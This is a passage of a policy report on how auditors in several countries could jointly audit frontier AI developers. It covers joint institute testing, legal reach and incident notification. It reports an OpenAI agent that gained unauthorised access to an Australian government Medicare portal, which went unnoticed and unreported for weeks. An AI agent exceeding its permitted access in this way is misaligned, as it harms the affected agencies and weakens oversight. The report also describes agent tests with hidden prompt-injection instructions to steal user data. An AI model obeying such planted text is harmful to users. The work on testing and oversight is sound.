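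A shared questionnaire did not always produce consistent definitions. In the report's chart, 58% of the countries, or seven of the 12, have a dedicated AI strategy. The text lists only six with an approved strategy and describes Albania's as still being drafted. EUROSAI seems to have counted Albania's draft with the approved strategies, but put Lithuania's draft, which the government never approved, in its own category.

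The answers about computing were even harder to compare. Some governments supplied detailed performance figures, while others wrote of "thousands of processor cores" or gave no figures at all. EUROSAI concedes that this limits comparison between countries. Auditors of a frontier programme would have the same problem with chip-hours, because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. If the developer in A trained on two generations of chips, the auditors in A and B would need to agree on how to convert hours on one into hours on the other before they compared totals.

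Incident counts may be the least comparable findings. Five of the six governments that answered reported no cybersecurity incidents in the previous year. The sixth reported one, a chatbot flaw that it fixed without ever putting the flawed version into service. Another government might not have counted that flaw. A report of zero incidents may also mean that nobody was looking for them, since only 30% of the governments that answered had mandatory cybersecurity protocols and training for people working on AI projects.

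### A parallel audit with a common report

EUROSAI calls the project a parallel audit, but under INTOSAI's GUID 9000 it was probably a coordinated audit, because the offices added a common report to their national ones. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026) announced the common report on 30 March as a "final consolidated report", the term GUID 9000 also uses for such a report.

EUROSAI reproduces national reports from six of the 12 participating countries: Estonia, France, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania and North Macedonia. France supplied two, published in April 2023 and November 2025, and the older one came out a year before the joint work began. One other country expected to publish by the end of 2026, and the remaining five had no confirmed publication. Those five offices contributed to the common report without a public national report to support their answers. This arrangement does not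 fully match either of GUID 9000's definitions.

Most of the common report consists of percentages that don't identify the countries, and a reader who doubts a figure can look up the evidence for only six of them. For an audit of a frontier programme, the partners could agree to include a national answer in the consolidated report only if the office has published its evidence or shown it to the other auditors.

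### Three joint tests by AI institutes

AI institutes have tried testing the same model together, which is closer to an audit of a frontier model. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied what each member did in the network's three published exercises and found no later ones.

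| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, for the language tests | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Two open-weight models | Two agents for fraud and leaks; two open-weight models for cybersecurity |
| Tasks | Academic knowledge, invented facts, several languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
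| Who judged the language tests | Roles of most members not documented | One AI model and human annotators | Two AI models and human annotators |

The first exercise was a pilot to see whether the institutes could test a model in the same way. They used a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, earlier exercises had shown that small changes of method can have a large effect on the results, so in July 2025 the institutes concentrated on methods and treated the models' scores as secondary.

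In February 2025, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as violent crime, privacy and intellectual property into languages ranging from French to Telugu. Singapore ran all the language tests on its own platform and wrote the guide that the human annotators followed. People who could read each language well then judged the answers. Kenya's team, for example, judged and analysed the answers in Kiswahili, where the models sometimes gave a disclaimer followed by part of the harmful instructions, which someone skimming could easily mistake for a refusal.

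### How nine institutes judged the same agents

The July 2025 exercise is the most useful of the three because it tested AI agents, which plan several steps and use tools such as email or a payment system. Every network member except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

For the tests on fraud and data leaks, each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's data. A third group involved no malice but still carried risk, such as emailing one of several people with the same name. Most tasks came from public collections, one of which France contributed. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud,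 including phishing and impersonation.

The larger agent passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. The larger agent did best in English, but Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages and types of risk.

An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but it could fail a harmless task by refusing, misusing the tools or doing something dangerous. In English, agents were unable to complete about 30% of harmless tasks. So a pass rate of 46% does not mean that the agent was dangerous the other 54% of the time. Two auditors could report the same score and still give their governments very different impressions of the risk.

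The sample was also small. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error would give:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08

Chance alone could move a pass rate of 46% by about eight percentage points in either direction. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, so much of the gap between two languages might disappear in a second run. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

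Human annotators decided the official results, but two AI models also judged every task, partly to test whether they could replace people. One disagreed with the humans on 23% of tasks on average and the other on 28%. That is only somewhat better than failing every answer automatically, which would have produced disagreement on roughly 35% of tasks, since agents passed about 35% overall.

The AI judges disagreed with the human judges most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task. But in Mandarin, both AI judges were stricter than the humans. A country that relied on an AI judge might therefore report a model as safer than a neighbouring country did, even if the only difference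 was how well the judge handled the language.

Human annotators also disagreed about whether a record showed harm. They argued over whether it is safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always dangerous. Some forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others more often marked cases as impossible to assess. The institutes' formula still counted unassessable tasks in the total, so marking more of them could lower a score. For example, an annotator who passed 70 of the 156 tasks would report 45%, but one who marked ten of those 70 as impossible to assess would report 38%.

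Each institute annotated between one and three languages, so a difference between languages could partly be a difference between annotators. Australia, Japan and Korea provided a partial check by reviewing Singapore's English labels. Auditors of a frontier model could extend that check by having bilingual annotators in two countries score the same sample of answers. If the annotators disagreed on 15% of the sample, a ten-point gap between the countries would be weak evidence of a real difference.

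The institutes had to translate the tools as well as the tasks, which caused problems. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looked the person up, the tool could fail, and the agent might then fail too. Most countries started with machine translation and corrected it by hand, but they could not test every translated tool. A weak result in one language might therefore come from a translation error rather than from the model.

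### The effect of settings

In tests of hacking skill, the Australian, British and European institutes used Cybench, a collection of 40 professional-level challenges, and Intercode, a collection of 79 easier ones. All three began with the same temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are), ten attempts at each task, the same tools and the same limit on how much text the model could process. Each then changed different settings to see the effect.

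The choice of tasks affected scores the most, since both models did far better on Intercode than on Cybench. If one country tested with Cybench and another with Intercode, they could learn almost nothing about whether they agreed by comparing scores. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes.

Raising the temperature clearly lowered Model E's success but had little effect on Model F. Korea also varied the temperature in the fraud and data-leak tests and found no significant effect on the larger agent. If a setting makes no difference to one model, auditors therefore can't assume it is harmless for another. UK AISI's online summary contradicts the full report by naming Model F as the one that got worse, so an auditor abroad who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

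Results also varied between attempts at the same task. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E was similarly inconsistent on 39. If two auditors each ran such a task once, one might report that the model could do it and the other that it couldn't, even if neither made a mistake. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts at each task might be a reasonable minimum for similar tests.

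The exercise did not settle whether the three institutes would have got the same score from the same test. The statistical model that best fitted the results included the AI model, the tasks, the temperature and several other settings, but not the institute that ran the test. To find out, each institute could have run the whole baseline separately, and they could have published the three scores side by side. This would have cost more and taught them less about settings, their main interest.

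### Agreement when one institute runs the tests

Much of the consistency in these exercises came from giving one institute control. In July 2025, Singapore ran the main fraud and data-leak tests on its platform, then sent the others the results, with instructions for annotating them and a tool for calculating the scores. This efficiently avoids accidental differences, but if Singapore had set up a test wrongly, the mistake would have affected the results in every language, and all nine participants could have agreed on a wrong result.

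Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran independent tests in both of the later exercises, and France, Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations in July 2025. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya contributed fraud tasks based on risks its own researchers had chosen, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the scoring rules.

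Adan and colleagues see this mainly as a problem of power, because a country that contributes questions but can't run the tests depends on others to decide what counts as a risk. Not running the tests also weakens the evidence that findings are comparable. Kenya's annotators could confirm that Singapore's records contained certain answers in Kiswahili, but not that the model would give those answers again. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run the models themselves. Canada is a rich country and may have preferred to specialise in languages.

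Several countries sharing an audit could keep the advantages of a single platform and still have an independent check. One institute would run all the tests, and another would repeat a random tenth of them on the same model version, with its own staff and computers. The second institute would need direct access to the model, which a developer is more likely to grant to two institutes than to ten.

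### American and British tests of the same model

In April 2024, the American and British governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would develop tests together. The institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December. Each institute used its own tests of the models' skills in areas such as biology, hacking and software development, and compared the results with those of other models.

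Two competent institutes can get very different results for the same model, as their cybersecurity tests of o1 show. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Of the challenges that the institute rated as suitable for an apprentice, o1 solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best of the other models.

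The institutes used different tasks, so their results could differ without either having made a mistake. Together, the results gave a fuller picture of how o1 compared with its rivals, but a government that had seen only one set would have had the wrong idea. Most of the British tasks were private, so outsiders could not run them to find out why the results differed. Auditors have good reason to keep some tasks private, but they could include the same small public set in every country's tests, which would give them at least one directly comparable score.

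The two institutes now seem to cooperate mostly on methods and on finding security flaws. In 2025 both worked with OpenAI, the Americans looking for ways to hijack its ChatGPT Agent and the British for ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. Dividing the work let them test more, but it produced no results that could be compared. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's July 2025 hacking tests used the American institute's version of Cybench, although the United States did not take part. Both institutes still belong to the network.

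### What the institutes agree on in 2026

In February 2026, the network published a list of open questions about testing AI. It completed its first guidance on best practice in time for a meeting in Seoul later that year. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which is for outside evaluators and builds on a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

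The guidance recommends that evaluators define a test's purpose before choosing its tasks. It covers how to make tests comparable, both when the model produces its answers (its settings, for example) and when people or software score them. It explains how to keep adjusting a test until the model shows what it can do, since a model that fails because of poor instructions may look safer than it is. It also covers record-keeping and common faults. These recommendations closely match the problems in the joint exercises, and an auditor who followed them would at least leave enough of a record for a foreign colleague to find out why two results differed.

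Evaluators who agree on good practice can still get different results, because they may each choose their tasks carefully and choose different ones. The guidance also leaves several problems open, and three members have published papers on them. Singapore's institute examines how to test a complete system, including its software and tools, rather than only the model. France's examines what to test first when time and money are short, and recommends starting with the decision that the results will inform.

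Canada's institute would prefer evaluators to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but to withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or let developers train on the questions. Tests of biological and cyber risks often contain such details, so the results that governments most need to compare may be the hardest for another country to check. Letting a foreign colleague run the secret test on site would solve part of this problem.

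The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents. Guidance is most needed there because the July 2025 exercise showed that agents' behaviour leaves far more to disagree about than a chatbot's answers do. The highest pass rate in that exercise for any combination of model and risk was about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise. Seah and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, because the models, tasks and subjects had all changed, and suggest only that agents may be harder to make safe.

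### From measurements to judgements of risk

There is much more evidence on whether auditors' measurements agree than on whether their judgements do. The European offices compared answers to factual questions about governments, and the AI institutes compared scores and the methods used to produce them. None of these projects required auditors in several countries to each decide whether a frontier model was safe enough to release, so nobody knows how often they would agree. The British institute said in 2024 that its tests were not meant to certify any system as safe.

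The closest evidence is that the annotators, who had a common guide and discussed difficult cases, could not always agree on whether an agent had done something harmful in a single task. Auditors assessing a whole programme have to make many more judgements of this kind, such as how likely an attack is and how much harm a country can tolerate. They might agree more easily on serious failures, since auditors from almost any country would object to storing model weights on an unprotected computer.

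Differences in judgement can be legitimate. The medical-device regulators described earlier share one audit report but make separate decisions, because each is responsible for its own patients. AI auditors could do the same if their reports separated measurement from judgement. The auditor in A would write that the model completed 30% of the simulated attacks, with the settings and the margin of error, and then explain in a separate paragraph why it considered this acceptable. The auditor in D could then use the figure even if it disagreed with that explanation.

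Auditors in different countries would disagree less if they used a common standard. If the developer's safety policy forbids releasing a model that scores above a certain limit, the auditors only need to establish whether the model exceeded it. They might still dispute whether the limit is too high, but their governments would know exactly what the dispute was about.

### Checking for comparability in the invented programme

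The auditors in the hypothetical programme could look for differences in their definitions and methods by all working on the same small sample and comparing their answers. They could do this before the audits start, when changes are easier to make.

| Audit question | How findings could differ for no good reason | Trial before the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Did training follow the stated safety policy? | A counts the chip-hours that the developer scheduled, and B those that the data centre charged for | Both calculate the total for the same week |
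| Who could copy the model weights? | One auditor counts everyone with permission, another only those who used it | All classify the same 20 accounts |
| Did the contractor run the tests before release as claimed? | Different model versions, settings, numbers of attempts or scoring rules | A and C rerun and score the same 50 tasks |
| Did the developer tell affected countries of serious incidents? | One auditor includes flaws found before launch, another only actual harm | All classify the same 20 invented incidents |

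The trial on incidents needs no access to the developer, so even the United States and China could try it. If each classified the same 20 invented cases and they disagreed on eight, they would learn where their definitions of a serious incident differ before they had to use the new incident channel for a real one. The trial on weights is more sensitive, because a real list of accounts would help a thief steal them, but the auditors could use an invented list instead.

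A successful trial would show only that the auditors apply the definitions the same way. It would not close an audit gap, such as the one around the contractor's copy of the weights in C. The consolidated report should therefore state how many countries each finding is based on, as EUROSAI's usually does, and name the countries that could not answer.

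## What legal power auditors have over developers abroad

Even when auditors agree on methods and definitions, they still need access to a developer's records. An auditor with a legal right to a document can ask a court at home to enforce it, but may have no way to enforce that right against a developer abroad.

Many countries claim prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules, over foreign companies whose conduct affects people at home. But enforcement jurisdiction, the power to make someone obey, for example by searching an office, normally stops at the border. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Country D in the invented programme could therefore order the developer in A to produce its training logs, but could not send inspectors to fetch them.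 If the developer refused, D could punish it only through something the developer has or wants in D, such as an office or customers.

The home country, A, is in a stronger position because it can usually order the developer to produce any records the developer controls, even if the server is in country B. But A has no such power over an independent data-centre company that does no business in A.

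### The European Union's powers

The European Commission currently has the strongest powers over foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It imposes stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The last duty makes a developer responsible for the security of its model in a data centre abroad, even if another company runs the building.

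The European Commission's AI Office examines developers and can appoint independent experts to help. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer has complied. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself and demand technical access, including to the source code. It can also make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

These powers became enforceable in August 2026, and the Commission issued its first binding information requests that month. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

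But the Commission can send its requests only to the model's provider. The data-centre company in B and the testing contractor in C are not providers, so the Commission would have to get their records through the developer. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models also gives officials no right to enter premises, although EU competition officials can search companies' offices inside the Union. The Act does not cover military and national security uses, and it probably does not cover some models that a developer uses only internally.

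The Commission has to protect trade secrets, but it may pass confidential information to a regulator outside the EU if the two have an arrangement that adequately protects that information. D's regulator should negotiate one before it needs the evidence, because European intelligence overseers have waited a long time for permission to talk.

### Audit laws in American states

Most of the leading developers are American, but no federal law requires them to have an audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes how several states have begun to fill the gap. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills.

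Illinois has gone furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent outside audit every year from 2028. They must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it annually and issue a report before they deploy a new model. The law governs access to the audit results, how long developers keep them and what they publish. Foreign governments will be able to read anything published, which may be the law's main benefit for a country such as D. But the auditors will be private, and they will probably get access to a data centre in B only if the developer's contract with the data centre allows it.

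California's two laws of 2026 regulate auditors, and neither seems to require developers to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards and procedures for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. A private audit firm that D sent to California would presumably have to register first, so governments planning a shared audit should find out early whether their chosen auditor qualifies. The register would also help with mutual recognition, because foreign regulators could at least see who California considers fit to audit. Virginia is further behind and has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system.

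New York's RAISE Act, a disclosure law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a new unit to enforce this and other technology laws. According to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), the unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted to AI, and the office was still hiring its lawyers. The incident reports will go to New York officials, who may have no reason to share them with the country where the incident happened.

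### Washington's moves against state laws

The federal government has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had already sued Colorado, which replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May before any court ruled.

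None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state law without Congress. The Justice Department nevertheless continued the campaign in November, announcing a larger task force that takes over the first one's work and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits over AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

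A bigger threat to the Illinois audits was the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits. On 19 November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would make the bill a minimum standard and let more protective state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

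The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without her Republican co-sponsor, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would also require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. It would still need President Trump's signature, and he has resisted new safety rules. On 2 December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The Illinois audits look safer than they did in July, but a foreign government shouldn't base its plans on them until the first reports appear.

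### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

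The accord covers some things the laws may miss. Its first layer includes models still in training, and the companies promised to watch for models that hack into systems in unintended ways. But the accord has no legal force. The National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not require companies to publish the audits. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

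Desai, whose firm sells such audits, warns that a developer could, for example, hire a firm that had helped design the safety controls it was assessing, and agree on a scope that left out the main risks. A foreign regulator that received only the favourable conclusion would have no way of knowing about either problem. The signatories did acknowledge that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

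| Rule | Who examines the developer | What they can demand | Reach abroad | What a foreign authority can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | Documents, information, access to the model and source code | Any developer that sells in the EU; suppliers only through the developer | Confidential evidence, with a suitable agreement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent private auditors, from 2028 | A yearly audit | Probably depends on the developer's contracts | Published results |
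| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered private auditors | Nothing from developers | Foreign auditors may have to register | The standards and the register |
| New York RAISE Act | State officials, from January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports | Large developers with models in use in New York | Published plans |
| White House accord | An auditor the developer chooses | What the developer agrees to show | What the developer agrees to show | What the developer agrees to share |

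The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share confidential evidence with foreign agencies in consumer-protection cases and gather evidence for them. The Act might cover an AI developer that misled customers about its safety testing. However, the FTC decides whether to help, and the Act expires in 2027 unless Congress renews it. Dechert (2026), a law firm's newsletter, also reports tensions between American and European regulators over cooperating on digital enforcement.

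### Clearview AI: shared evidence, separate decisions

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells facial recognition searches to police and security agencies. It does not build frontier models, but regulators in several countries have tried to control it from abroad for long enough that their efforts can be compared.

The British and Australian privacy regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), opened a joint investigation in July 2020. A memorandum of understanding and an international arrangement for enforcing privacy law together already allowed them to cooperate. They gathered the evidence together and then, as OAIC (2021) explained, considered the outcome separately because each worked under its own law.

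| | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's decision | October 2021: Clearview broke the law and must stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it has | May 2022: £7.5 million fine and an order to stop collecting and delete UK residents' data |
| First challenge | Tribunal found breaches; Clearview withdrew in August 2023 before it made final orders | October 2023: tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction |
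| Second challenge | None | October 2025: Upper Tribunal ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction |
| Latest position | August 2024: order stands, but the regulator will take no further action | October 2026: Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal; no ruling reported by early December |

British data protection law can cover a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In the British Clearview case, the first tribunal accepted that connection but held that the law did not apply because Clearview was serving foreign governments. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). It held that a private company does not escape the law just because its clients do police or security work. It also held that monitoring can include software collecting and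 sorting images for possible later use, even if no person is watching.

At the Court of Appeal, Clearview argued that the law covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves. Its lawyer said that 190 of its 236 clients were police, federal investigators or military bodies, and the rest were also in law enforcement or national security, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The ICO pointed to Clearview's advertising, which offered intelligence about human activities and trends in behaviour. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the campaign group Privacy International, which supports the ICO, argued in writing that even Clearview does not claim a government's immunity for its own activities.

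If the ICO wins, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which must still decide whether the fine was justified. More than six years after the investigation began, the British courts have not settled whether the regulator could act. In Canada, British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld its privacy commissioner's findings against Clearview in February 2026. Borden Ladner Gervais' *Beyond BC* (2026) explains that collecting residents' data was likely to create a sufficient connection with the province, even if the company had stopped doing business there.

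The Australian regulator won, but early in 2024 news reports suggested that Clearview was still collecting Australians' images. The OAIC replied in its *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024) that the reports relied on old statements from the tribunal case, and the privacy commissioner decided not to put more resources into pursuing a company that several countries had already investigated. She left the order in force without establishing whether Clearview had obeyed it, which an auditor with access to the company's database might have been able to do.

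Jurisdiction should be easier to establish over a frontier developer, because it normally has paying customers in the countries that want to audit it. The same dispute could still arise if a developer sold a model only to foreign armed forces, or trained one on the data of people in a country where it sold nothing. Lawmakers could avoid some of these disputes by covering developers whose systems affect people in the country, whoever the customers are. The joint investigation itself worked well. The two regulators investigated the facts together but issued separate decisions, so the British dispute did not affect the Australian order.

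### The Medicare portal: who knew, and when

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public health spending gained unauthorised access to a restricted portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The incident tested notification, the fourth question in the invented programme, with Australia as country D.

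The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to the Medicare portal to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026); it was 19 June in Australia. OpenAI says it learned of the incident in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents released in November at a senator's request, shows that OpenAI had logged it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about the incident on 10 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later.

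Australia waited 83 days for the email. For up to 54 days OpenAI had not noticed the incident, and for at least 29 it had noticed but not told the Australians. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, if it had run from 12 August, would have brought the warning forward by about 26 days. It would not have shortened the longer delay before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. To address that delay, Australia would need to require developers to monitor their agents as well as report on them, and an auditor would need to check that the monitoring worked.

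Australia was responsible for part of the delay. OpenAI had written to a general mailbox, according to a BBC report cited in TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*. A government that wants prompt warnings should give developers a named contact who is on duty at weekends. This would cost almost nothing and require no new law.

Australian parliamentary committees can summon people and documents in Australia, but have no practical way to compel engineers in San Francisco to give evidence. A parliamentary inquiry into AI was already able to ask about the breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI's models, and the company agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). At a hearing in Sydney in October, Kwon apologised and said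 that staff had treated the incident as a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts, when they should have contacted ministers directly. He said OpenAI had since begun monitoring its tests in real time and had told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

The committee also heard from Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, who said the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar intrusions into Australian government sites and found none. That may well be true, but the committee could not check it. It could not read Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs, or send an auditor to do so. The most precise public account of the delay came from emails and texts held by the Australian government, which a senator could obtain without the companies' agreement.

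The committee has since asked the government to require independent safety audits, with access to the companies' systems. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government has accepted a review's recommendations for compulsory incident reporting and for a regulator that can evaluate models itself and impose penalties. The government intends to introduce the bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome compulsory reporting, but until the law passes, companies can choose whether to disclose such incidents.

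### What a country without a developer can do

Australia has no leading frontier developer, and neither do most of the countries whose leaders called for controls in September 2026. Such countries can put pressure on a developer abroad mainly through market access, data centre permits, government purchases and private contracts.

Market access is the most powerful of these for a large or rich country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check. Italy got these changes without entering OpenAI's premises in California, though the possibility that other EU members would follow its example no doubt helped.

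The same authority had less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italy ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but DeepSeek had already published its model weights, so anyone could still run the model on their own computer. Threatening to restrict market access gives a regulator little leverage over a developer that doesn't need the market or has already released its weights.

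A developer may also prefer to leave a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-and-text models in the EU, because it found the rules unpredictable. Or its home government may retaliate. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the country. A small state would find such pressure much harder to resist than the EU does.

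The size of the penalty also matters. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, so officials have someone to question. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

Permits for data centres are useful because they give inspectors a building to visit. The Australian committee wants companies to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, early access to new models as a condition of training frontier models in Australia, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. A host country can also impose legal obligations on the data-centre company, which the European Commission cannot do under the AI Act. But the Australian condition would apply only to companies that train there, and an AI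 agent can enter an Australian website from a data centre anywhere.

A government can set conditions on what it buys without passing a new law, so a health ministry could add them to its next contract within months. It might require the supplier to report incidents to a named official within 72 hours and to hand over any audit it has already given another government. Even the original FRONTIER Act would have left American states free to set conditions on their purchases. But the buyer has to insist on these terms before it signs the contract, as the fighter-aircraft auditors learned.

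A private contract can be easier to enforce abroad than a regulatory fine. Courts generally won't collect another country's fines, so if D fined a developer that had no assets in D, D would probably have to ask A's government for help collecting. But more than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. If the developer broke an audit clause in a contract with D's government, and the contract provided for arbitration, D could ask a court in A to enforce any award it won. Arbitrators award money more readily than access, so the contract should set a payment for each week that the developer withholds records.

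In the invented programme, D's easiest option would be to ask for the results of audits that others have already required of the developer. If the developer sells in the EU, it may already have answered the Commission's questions about its security and incidents, and could send D the same answers with little work. D could make this a condition of selling to its hospitals, and offer to keep the answers confidential. D would still rely on questions that others had chosen, and would learn nothing about the contractor's copy of the weights in C if nobody had asked about it.
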